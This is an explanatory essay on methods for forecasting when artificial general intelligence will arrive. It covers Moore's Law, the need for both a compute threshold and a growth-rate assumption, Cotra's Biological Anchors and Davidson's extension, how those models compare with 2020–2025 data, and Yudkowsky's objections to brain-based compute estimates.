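# Philosophical arguments and computing trends as evidence for when AGI will arrive

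## What a claim about the arrival of AGI has to contain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, uses the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter or looser definition can move the expected date by decades. In this field, a timeline is a claim about when AGI will arrive. It is most useful as a set of probabilities over years, such as 10 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2045, because a single year doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is.

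Claims about when AGI will arrive are about as old as the computer. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that machines would pass his conversational test about 30 per cent of the time by 2000. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) notes that later writers have given every answer from "impossible" to "within a few years". Some of them extrapolate a measured trend, usually in computing power or AI test results. Others argue from the nature of mind, knowledge, computation or probability, with little or no measurement. A dated forecast needs both a view of what would count as AGI, or suffice for it, and a view of how fast the world is moving towards that point. It is an open question which of the two can come from philosophy.

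### Compute and Moore's Law

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP with no final S measures a quantity of calculation, such as the size of a training run, while FLOPS measures operations per second, such as the speed of a chip. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states over AI, compares the two to a stock and a flow: a machine that runs at one petaFLOPS (a quadrillion operations per second) for a day of 86,400 seconds performs 86,400 petaFLOP. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two; Sarma and colleagues at one point describe training compute as a count of operations per second.

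Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely to mean that computing keeps getting cheaper. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained how the cost of each component depended on how many a circuit held. Adding components made each one cheaper, since they all shared one piece of silicon and one package, until the growing share of defective circuits outweighed the saving. At any time, therefore, some number of components gave the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

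Moore based his forecast on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975, after the forecast had come true, he lowered the predicted rate to a doubling every two years. The industry then adopted his forecast as a timetable, and engineers worked to keep up with it. Intel's *Press Kit* describes Moore's Law as an observation that became a target, not a law of nature.

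Moore could attach a year to 65,000 components because he had a starting level and a rate of growth. He also listed things that such chips would make possible, including home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, but he gave no years for these. He had not said how many components a home computer needs, and without that number nobody could have read its date off his graph. Most arguments that use Moore's curve to predict AGI have the same gap, because they don't say how much computing power AGI needs.

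### Four claims that writers run together

In debates about AGI, people easily shift between four claims: that AGI is impossible, that it is possible, that it will arrive if some condition holds, and that it will arrive by a given year.

The claim that AGI is possible is compatible with arrival next spring, arrival in the year 3000, and no arrival at all, since people do not build everything they could. A conditional claim is more informative because it sets a latest or earliest arrival date relative to another event. Supporters of whole brain emulation hold that simulating a sufficiently detailed scan of a human brain on a computer would produce an AI. If they are right, AGI will arrive no later than the first successful simulation. The physicist David Deutsch holds that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of how knowledge works. If he is right, AGI will arrive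 no earlier than that understanding. Neither view gives a year without a separate estimate of when the simulation or the discovery will happen.

A claim that AGI will arrive by a given year implies that AGI is possible, but AGI could be possible and still not arrive by then. The probability of AGI by 2040 equals the probability that AGI is possible multiplied by the probability that it arrives by 2040 given that it is possible. Suppose an argument raises a reader's confidence that AGI is possible from 50 to 100 per cent and has no bearing on anything else. The reader's probability of AGI by 2040 doubles, as does the probability for 2100 and every other year, so the argument gives the reader no new reason to expect AGI early or late.

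### The classification of 2014

Armstrong and colleagues treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. A statement counts if someone who accepted it would expect to see different things from someone who rejected it. By this test, the conservation of energy is a very broad prediction that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. They sort predictions about AI into four types, then apply their scheme to five famous predictions and a database of dated forecasts.

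- Timelines and outcome predictions give the date of a milestone, as Turing did for the year 2000.
- Scenarios say what will follow if certain conditions come about. The economist Robin Hanson's example is that a human-level AI which is easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment.
- Plans say that people who carry out a certain project will reach a certain goal. Brain scanning is the example.
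- Issues and metastatements cover problems with some or all approaches to AI, outright impossibility claims, and general statements about the whole field. Deutsch's claim about knowledge belongs here.

The claim that AGI will arrive by a given year is a timeline, the conditional claims are spread across the other three types, and the claim that AGI is impossible is a metastatement. The bare claim that AGI is possible doesn't fit well into any of the four types. No period of failure, however long, would refute it, though a single working machine would refute the impossibility claim. The possibility claim therefore hardly counts as a prediction under the falsifiability test, which is one reason to be careful when someone offers it as support for a date.

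The paper also lists six methods of prediction, which are separate from the types of prediction. A causal model predicts an outcome from the forces that produce it, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a pattern without explaining what drives it. The paper's example is Moore's Law, which has worked very well. Someone taking the outside view groups a new case with old ones and expects it to behave like them. One such argument is that AI should grow exponentially because it is a computing technology, and transistor counts, disk sizes, network capacity and pixels per dollar have all grown exponentially. People who argue this way seldom say why the cases belong together. Philosophical arguments are another method. The simplest are claims that AI is impossible, while the more careful ones identify problems that its builders will have to solve, or promising ways to solve them. The last two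 methods are expert judgement and non-expert judgement, and the paper counts eminent people speaking outside their own field as non-experts.

The list is loose, as its makers admit, and forecasters mix the methods freely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached his dates with an outside view and a causal model, using Moore's Law as an input to both and his own expertise to combine them. Even a forecast that seems to rest on a trend alone is usually a mixture, as Armstrong and colleagues point out in a footnote. If an expert says that AI will arrive when computers reach a particular level of ability, Moore's Law can help estimate when they will reach it. But transistor counts are not evidence that computers of that level will lead to AI, so the reader must trust the expert on that point.

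### Threshold and rate

That footnote lacks a threshold assumption, a premise about what level of computing power or performance amounts to AGI or suffices for it. A claim about when AGI will arrive also needs a rate assumption, a premise about how fast the world is approaching that level.

An invented example shows how they fit together. Anna, a philosopher, argues that thinking is a kind of computation, and concludes that a powerful enough computer could think. Ben, an engineer, has found that the most powerful computers double in power every two years. If that trend continues, the most powerful computer in 2046 will, after ten doublings, be about a thousand times as powerful as the one in 2026. Even if both are right, Anna can't say when AGI will arrive, and Ben can say when computers will reach a given power but not whether any of them will be AGI. They can't get a date by combining their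 results, because neither has said how powerful a computer has to be to think.

Then Carla claims that a machine a thousand times as powerful as today's would be enough. Now a date follows, by a short formula:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂ (level needed ÷ level today)

With a two-year doubling time, a thousandfold increase in computing power takes twenty years, which puts AGI in 2046. If Carla had said a million, it would take forty years, which puts AGI in 2066. Each further factor of ten in the threshold adds about 6.6 years. An error in the rate instead multiplies the whole wait, so a three-year doubling time would move the dates to 2056 and 2086. Carla's claim is the threshold assumption and Ben's is the rate assumption. Anna has made Carla's claim easier to believe, because a threshold in computing power makes little sense unless computation can produce thought, but she has not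 shown how high the threshold is.

Real forecasts have the same parts. According to Sarma and colleagues, compute-based models project when available computing power will reach an anchor point, typically an estimate of the brain's own capacity. Those estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". The RAND review adds that the amount of compute put into a system does not by itself determine what the system can do. Trends in test scores are closer to what matters, but how a score relates to general intelligence is also unclear, so someone still has to say which score would be enough.

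The rate is also an assumption, because growth measured in the past may not continue at the same pace. Moore doubled his own estimate of the doubling time, which is enough to turn a ten-year wait into a twenty-year one. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that overall AI progress up to 2030 will slow or level off because of a shortage of data or energy, that it will continue at its present pace, or that it will speed up dramatically because AI systems begin to help with AI research.

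### Why a year needs a premise about time

Anna's difficulty is a matter of logic, and it resembles a well-known complaint by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who objected that writers on morals pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. According to *Facts, Values and Quanta*, the lesson is that no argument can output a moral injunction unless a moral assumption was among its inputs. The paper then applies this lesson to probability.

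An argument that AGI will arrive in a particular year needs a premise containing a quantity of time, such as a doubling time, the age of a research field or the length of a construction project. Purely conceptual arguments have no such premise, because they concern things like the meaning of "understanding", the limits of formal proof or the nature of explanation. The quantity must also bear on how long AGI will take to develop. An estimate of the brain's operations per second includes a unit of time, but it describes only the brain's speed and gives no information about how soon engineers will match it.

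This rule is about which conclusions follow from which premises. Most philosophers who give dates have added an unstated premise about time, and that premise may be good, so the rule doesn't show that they made an error. The parallel with Hume doesn't prove the rule, and several kinds of argument seem to break it.

The simplest claim about when AGI will arrive is that it never will. If AGI is impossible, it will not exist by 2040. That conclusion includes a year, even though the premises behind it may not mention time at all. In the same way, a physicist who rules out perpetual motion machines rules them out for every century.

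Bounds are a harder case. If Carla's thousandfold machine is necessary for AGI, 2046 is the earliest possible date. If it is sufficient, 2046 is the latest, provided somebody builds the machine and uses it for that purpose. A philosopher might defend either claim on conceptual grounds alone, and so settle which kind of bound the date is. But the year comes from Ben's trend, so it is debatable how much the philosopher contributes to the bound.

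Finally, some forecasts use only elapsed time. AI research dates from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and has gone about seventy years without a success that everyone accepts. Some general rules of probability convert the length of an unsuccessful search into a chance of success in the years ahead. Such a forecast still technically contains a quantity of time, the seventy years, but making it requires no curve, no threshold and hardly any knowledge of computers or minds.

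## The case for dating AGI from growth in computing power

Forecasters who use computing power to predict when AGI will arrive usually base the amount required on the human brain and the growth rate on past trends in chips and spending.

The argument starts from the brain, a physical object that does a finite amount of processing and is generally intelligent. Some finite amount of computation must therefore be enough for general intelligence. Like Anna's argument, this step assumes that computers can do what brains do, which even firm sceptics of early AGI often grant. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) accepts that AGI is possible with a brain's worth of compute, and focuses instead on how much the first AGIs will need.

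The next premise is that the supply of computing grows predictably, as it has for decades. The last is that researchers find the software once the hardware is cheap enough to experiment on. In support of this last premise, a 2022 guide to compute forecasts from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that people proposed many of today's successful methods decades before researchers had enough compute to make them competitive. There is also evidence that more compute brings steady gains. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the errors of language models fell along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grew, and that the curve held across a millionfold range. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), cites this result.

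If all three premises hold, AGI should arrive at about the time when somebody can afford the necessary computation.

### From Good to Kurzweil

In an early forecast of this kind, the statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1970 that a machine with intelligence comparable to a person's would arrive in 1993, plus or minus ten years. According to Shah and colleagues, he used an existing estimate that the brain has about 10¹² neurons and assumed that electronic parts would keep shrinking.

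In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain. He compared the retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. He inferred from market trends that affordable hardware of that power would arrive in the 2020s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument the same year, adding that governments and companies would have strong military and economic reasons to build such machines. He argued that machine intelligence might vastly surpass human intelligence within the first third of the 21st century.

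Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known version in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ synaptic transactions per second and allowed a thousand calculations for each, so a full emulation would need about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. He thought 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to do the same work as every region of the brain without copying its parts, and expected hardware that powerful by 2020. He treated software as a separate problem, and predicted 2029 for a machine that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test with two-hour interviews.

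The hardware arrived roughly on time. In his 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander mentions a Japanese supercomputer that performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, ten times Kurzweil's lower figure. It didn't lead to AGI, partly because modern AI systems have to learn, and training a system takes far more calculation than running it afterwards. A computer fast enough to run a brain-sized model may be nowhere near powerful enough to train one. Later forecasters therefore moved the threshold from the speed of the brain to the amount of calculation needed to train something like it.

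### Biological Anchors

The most influential forecast of the newer kind is Biological Anchors, a model that Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. AGI is defined by ability rather than impact, but a system with that much impact would probably have to be about as capable as a person.

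Cotra asked when a single project might be able to afford the compute to train a transformative model. She chose this question partly because training one enormous model is a brute-force approach. Epoch AI describes the answer as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive, since a cleverer method could produce it sooner.

Cotra started with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal does about as much work as one FLOP, which makes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith's range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra then looked at how human designs compare with evolved ones in other fields and decided that an AI would probably be somewhat less efficient than a brain, so she multiplied the estimate by ten, to 10¹⁶.

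There is no formula for calculating the compute needed to train a system from the speed of the trained system, so Cotra used six estimates, the "anchors" of the title. Three of them treat the AI as an ordinary neural network with the brain's processing power. They differ in the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience the system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. In Alexander's example, a gambler at a slot machine gets feedback in a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years for it. The table gives the medians and weights from Epoch AI's summary. All the figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

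| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Processing by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
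| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Processing by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Alexander's essay gives the short horizon 20 per cent and the long horizon 15 per cent, the reverse of Epoch AI's figures, but the three neural network anchors total 65 per cent in both accounts.

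The lowest and highest anchors come from multiplication. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for the roughly 10⁹ seconds of childhood and youth performs 10²⁴ in total, barely more than it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Somebody would probably have built human-level AI already if that were enough, and Cotra's adjusted figure is far higher. For evolution, she multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by about 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ operations per second for each animal. The last figure is for a nematode worm, because worms so outnumber larger animals that the larger ones hardly affect the total.

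With a threshold in hand, Cotra needed the rate at which projects would approach it. She combined three trends.

- The price of compute halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly to about $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, until it reaches 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra took that ceiling from earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

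A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, which Alexander puts at about twenty times all the money in the world. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every two and a half years, the middle of Cotra's range, the amount of compute required would halve eight times by 2040. The price of compute would also halve eight times, bringing the cost of the run down to about $150 billion. Spending that started at $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every two years would reach about $180 billion by 2040, so a project could first afford a run of this size in about that year.

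Cotra did the same calculation over her whole range of thresholds and got a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. She rounded her own median to 2050. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

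### Why the threshold matters less than it seems to

Cotra's forecast is easy to ridicule because it uses a count of prehistoric worms, and its thresholds are very uncertain. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Defenders of the method can answer that exponential growth crosses orders of magnitude quickly.

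A simplified calculation, not Cotra's own, shows how quickly. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Suppose that AGI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of that year, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. Suppose also that effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows by the same factor every year. The formula from Carla's example then becomes:

years to wait = 12 ÷ log₁₀ (yearly growth factor)

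If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in 21.6 years, in 2041. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the gap closes in 11.7 years, in 2031. A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by only 1.8 years at the slower rate and 1.0 year at the faster one. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, which amounts to 23 years of growth at the slower rate and less than 13 at the faster. If growth continues, a forecaster can therefore get the decade roughly right despite a very large error about the brain.

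Cotra's model gives later dates than 2041 mainly because growth in effective compute slows. On her assumptions, spending on the largest training run rises about a thousandfold between 2020 and 2025, and effective compute grows about sevenfold a year. After 2025 spending takes two years to double, and the three trends together multiply effective compute by only about 2.5 a year. By a rough calculation, spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042. From then on it can rise only as fast as the economy, and effective compute grows about 1.8-fold a year. At these rates, effective compute takes until 2046 or 2047 to grow by the twelve orders of magnitude. The anchors that require more compute, and the 10 per cent probability reserved for thresholds above all the anchors, push the median later still. Slower growth also makes errors in the threshold matter more. At 1.8-fold a year, raising the threshold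 by one order of magnitude delays the date by about four years.

Alexander tested the model in 2022 by changing several inputs together. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, slowed economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This was weaker evidence that the forecast was robust than it appeared, because the changes partly cancelled out. Faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward, while a lower spending ceiling and a slower fall in hardware prices push it back. He also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every year and a half, but the true rate turned out to be much faster.

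### Davidson's update

Cotra's model assumes that people develop AI without AI's help. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended the model to include that help. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, defines AGI as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He kept Cotra's approach to the threshold for AGI, but assumed that AI able to do some of those tasks would appear at lower levels of effective compute. In his model, growth in effective compute accelerates as these systems take over part of the work of improving chips and algorithms, and as investors see what they can do. More capable systems then arrive sooner and take over more of the work.

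Davidson's median date was 2043, about ten years before Cotra's. His central estimate was that going from AI that can do a fifth of human cognitive work, measured by economic value, to AI that can do nearly all of it would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute and about three years. The rate of progress in his model therefore depends partly on how near the threshold is, so an error about what AI can already do affects the estimates of both the rate and the remaining distance.

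### The models against the data

By 2025, five years of data were available to check these inputs. Alexander's 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* makes the comparison using an analysis by John Crox and growth figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. This was a considerable success, because a billion-dollar training run seemed extravagant in 2020. They had left out the length of training runs, which also grew.

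Cotra and Davidson erred most on algorithmic progress. They had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30 per cent a year, but according to Epoch AI's figures it was improving by 200 per cent. Training compute was growing 3.6-fold a year and its efficiency threefold, so effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the two models.

Cotra acknowledged that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute an image classifier needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. By 2019 that amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached, so she assumed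 a halving time of two to three years.

Her adjustment explains only part of the error. A halving every 16 months is a gain of about 68 per cent a year, still far below 200 per cent. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, matching AlexNet, which was easy by 2019. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones, where there is still much to improve.

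Recent estimates for language models agree on a much faster pace. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, lists three, which correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. These come from different kinds of evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Epoch AI estimated the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hans Gundlach and colleagues worked from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

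Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 for AGI when it uses Epoch AI's growth rates. Sarma and colleagues also cite Crox's February 2025 analysis for a shift from about 2040 to about 2030. But Crox changed both the growth rate and the threshold, which is the effective compute required for full automation. The faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from his judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. That would make full automation much nearer than Davidson had supposed, so Crox lowered the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

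The rate correction is well supported because it replaces an assumption with measurements. The evidence for the threshold correction is much weaker, since nobody had measured what share of AI research the systems of 2024 could do, and Crox himself considered anything from 1 to 10 per cent plausible. Better data on growth alone would not have brought Davidson's forecast to 2030, because about half of the ten-year shift depends on a new judgement about how far away AGI was.

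Cotra spent most of her effort on the model's threshold, which also attracted most of the mockery. Alexander finds that the extreme anchors hardly mattered because they cancelled out. A model with only the brain anchor and a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. The critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist objected more generally to the method, though nostalgebraist briefly mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms. None of this confirms Cotra's thresholds, because the data for 2020 to 2025 test how fast effective compute grew, and only the arrival of AGI could show how much of it was necessary.

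### How little of the growth is Moore's Law

Good's forecast and, in large part, Kurzweil's can fairly be called extrapolations of Moore's Law. People often describe forecasts of this kind that way, but Moore's Law is a poor description of the growth in AI since 2010.

The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Shah and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues put the growth at four- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Less than five years earlier, GPT-3 had used about a thousandth as much, which also implies growth of a little over fourfold a year. If the trend at the time continued, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

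The sources of this growth are easiest to compare in doublings. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year. The cost of training the leading systems rose 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, so higher spending supplied about 1.3 of the two, and cheaper computing and longer training runs supplied the rest. Better algorithms halved the required compute every eight months, which added the equivalent of another 1.5 doublings a year, for a total of about 3.5 doublings of effective compute. Moore's Law in its proper sense amounts to half a doubling a year, or a seventh of the total. At that pace, the twelve orders of magnitude in the simplified example would take eighty years, and AGI would arrive in 2100.

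The other six-sevenths of the growth depends largely on investors and researchers, so the end of Moore's Law wouldn't by itself stop it. The physical limits of computing are also far away. Shah and colleagues cite a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd under which Moore's Law could continue until 2250. Fourfold annual growth is faster than the peak rates at which mobile phones spread in the 1980s and solar power spread in the 2000s. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined the supply of power, chips and data, and the time signals take to pass through a very large network. They concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be technically feasible by 2030. Money is a nearer limit than physics, since developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to keep up that pace.

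Spending can't rise 2.4-fold a year for long after 2030. If a training run cost $200 billion in 2030, one in 2035 would cost about $16 trillion at that rate. If spending levelled off and the other trends continued, effective compute would grow a little under fivefold a year, and each order of magnitude would take about a year and a half instead of one. The slowdown could well be sharper, because the pace of algorithmic progress seems to depend on how much companies invest. Ten years of 10.7-fold growth from 2020 would cover a little over ten orders of magnitude. If the threshold is twelve orders above GPT-3, as in the example, effective compute would be a little under two orders short of it in 2030. If the threshold is as high as the evolution anchor, most of the last eight orders would have to come at the slower pace.

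## The case that computing power cannot fix the date

A forecast based on computing power can be roughly right even if its estimate of how much compute AGI needs is far off, because exponential growth soon makes up a few orders of magnitude. This holds only if AGI needs some fixed amount of compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks it doesn't. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", is a dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, Open Philanthropy (the foundation where Cotra built her model) and an unnamed forecaster. Yudkowsky wrote both sides, so his opponents' speeches show only how he understood their views.

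### What the builders know

Yudkowsky makes the date depend on three quantities.

- The computing power available in each year. This makes a regular graph that people can extend.
- How much people know in each year about cognition and algorithms. This grows, but nobody has a good way to measure it.
- How much computing power it takes to build AGI with a given amount of knowledge. About this people know almost nothing.

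Let C(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) the knowledge available in that year, and R(K) the computing power that builders with knowledge K would need. AGI then becomes feasible in the first year in which

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moore's Law applies only to C. Carla's thousandfold machine was a value for R, but R falls as people learn more, so any single value holds for only one state of knowledge. Yudkowsky imagines giving the researchers of 1960 an unlimited computer. They knew so little that their quickest way to AGI might have been to rerun evolution, with programs competing for about 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks by making many small corrections, reduces that figure by about ten orders of magnitude. At the other extreme, he imagines a textbook from the future that would explain how to build AGI on a home computer from 1995.

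His next premise is that the brain is a poor guide to R because it computes so differently from a chip. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and by a rule of thumb in neuroscience, a moment of perception takes the brain no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this with a vast number of neurons working at once. A chip can take a billion steps in sequence. One fast machine can do the work of many slow ones, but the reverse isn't always possible, since some steps have to wait for the results of others. Yudkowsky also puts the brain's energy use at about half a million times the physical minimum for its computation. He is confident that engineers who knew enough could build a mind as capable as a person's with less computation than a brain uses.

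The energy figure is open to dispute. Jacob_cannell, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, suggests that chips and brains are already constrained by much the same physical limits. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the figure. He needs only the weaker claim that nobody knows whether the first AGI will use more or less computation than a brain, or by how much.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argues that predicting AGI's arrival from the brain's operations per second, as Moravec does, is as mistaken as predicting it from the brain's power consumption. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI needs 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec's comparison seems more reasonable only because people understand roughly how brains and chips use energy, but not how brains use computation or how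 the first AGI will.

He thinks Cotra made the same mistake with a different quantity. She replaced the speed of the brain with the computation needed to train something like it, but the builders of the first AGI may not train anything like that. In that case, her estimates of model size and the number of training steps would not apply to the AGI they build.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied later the same month. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systems had steadily improved as they used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought that computation, unlike power, roughly meets these conditions.

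The parody therefore works against anyone who argues from equal quantities alone, as Moravec does in Yudkowsky's dialogue. It is much weaker against someone who has seen performance rise with compute, but that person relies mainly on the observed rise and uses the brain only to estimate how far along the curve AGI might lie. Yudkowsky's objection to using the brain that way still applies.

### "Eventually" without "when"

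Yudkowsky has no doubt that AGI is coming. Brains are generally intelligent, so the problem has a solution, and people keep working on it and slowly learning more. If the computing power AGI requires keeps falling while the computing power available keeps rising, there will eventually be enough. He calls this a good bet, not a logical necessity. Someone can make that bet without knowing either amount, but can't use it to predict when AGI will arrive.

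Yudkowsky's examples include heavier-than-air flight and nuclear weapons. Some people foresaw each of them, but two years before each arrived, others still said it was fifty years away. Similarly, people could worry for years about a global pandemic without being able to forecast one for November 2019. Yudkowsky also jokes about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if that were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the present minimum. Ben's doubling time had the same limitation.

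Yudkowsky thought Cotra's median of 2050 was too late, but if all this is right, it is hard to see how he could know that. He has his Open Philanthropy character raise this objection. If her method shows roughly how much compute would be enough, it sets a latest date, and if it doesn't, nobody can say that it errs on the late side. Yudkowsky admits that the objection has some merit. He holds that the biological estimates provide very little information about the date and, separately, that on his own model AGI will probably come sooner than Cotra thought. He declines to name a year but accepts that he behaves like someone whose median falls well before 2050.

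Yudkowsky's separate model is a view about how fast research moves. He thinks three decades is long enough for large changes of method in a heavily researched field. Developers also look for the cheapest and quickest route, so they are unlikely to wait until 2050 for a very expensive one to become affordable. This view assumes a rate of progress, though he has no graph to support it. His criticism of Cotra does not depend on that assumption and would be equally sound if he expected AGI in 2300.

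Doubt about a forecast also does not automatically favour a later date. A character called Humbali urges Yudkowsky to be humble and move his estimate towards 2050, arguing that a wider spread of probabilities shows less confidence. Yudkowsky answers with a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away. That forecast has an enormous spread, but it is still very confident, because it implies about a 99 per cent chance of no AGI in the next thousand years.

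### Better algorithms as extra compute

Cotra's model accounted for the growth of knowledge by including a steady rate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky objects that this treats new knowledge as if it only reduced the compute that old methods need. Her rate implies that algorithms became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 if given fifty times the compute. He finds this absurd, because the older techniques had no good way to use the extra compute. For example, the winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models, and a single larger model would not have done better.

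Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives measurements from chess in the comments on the essay. To win the 1995 world computer championship, a programmer with modern software would have needed about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. A programmer with modern hardware and the old software could have won for well under a thousandth of what the winner spent on compute. By this measure, hardware progress mattered far more. But software matters more if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old programs can't reach that level with any practical amount of compute. How much compute a better algorithm is worth therefore depends on the level of performance, and nobody has observed the level AGI requires.

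Compute can still be the best single input to a forecast. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI has grown by only a few, so compute probably explains more of the progress. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggests that each algorithm improves with compute over some range and then levels off, and that researchers find a new one with a longer range in time to keep the overall curve smooth. If so, the curve can be a good guide even though no single algorithm would have followed it. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy asks why the same smooth relation should persist across very different algorithms. Xu's account describes this regularity but doesn't explain it, so it gives little assurance that the curve will stay smooth when the method next changes.

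### The assumption that Moore's Law continues

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a narrower objection from the blogger nostalgebraist, who thought Cotra's model rested mainly on the assumption that Moore's Law continues. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will eventually have enough for AGI, even if the only method that works is to simulate half a billion years of animal evolution. The model's elaborate estimates of the brain would then add little.

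Alexander found this hard to follow. The model assumes that Moore's Law won't fail too soon, just as it assumes that no meteor will strike, but given those assumptions it usefully calculates a date.

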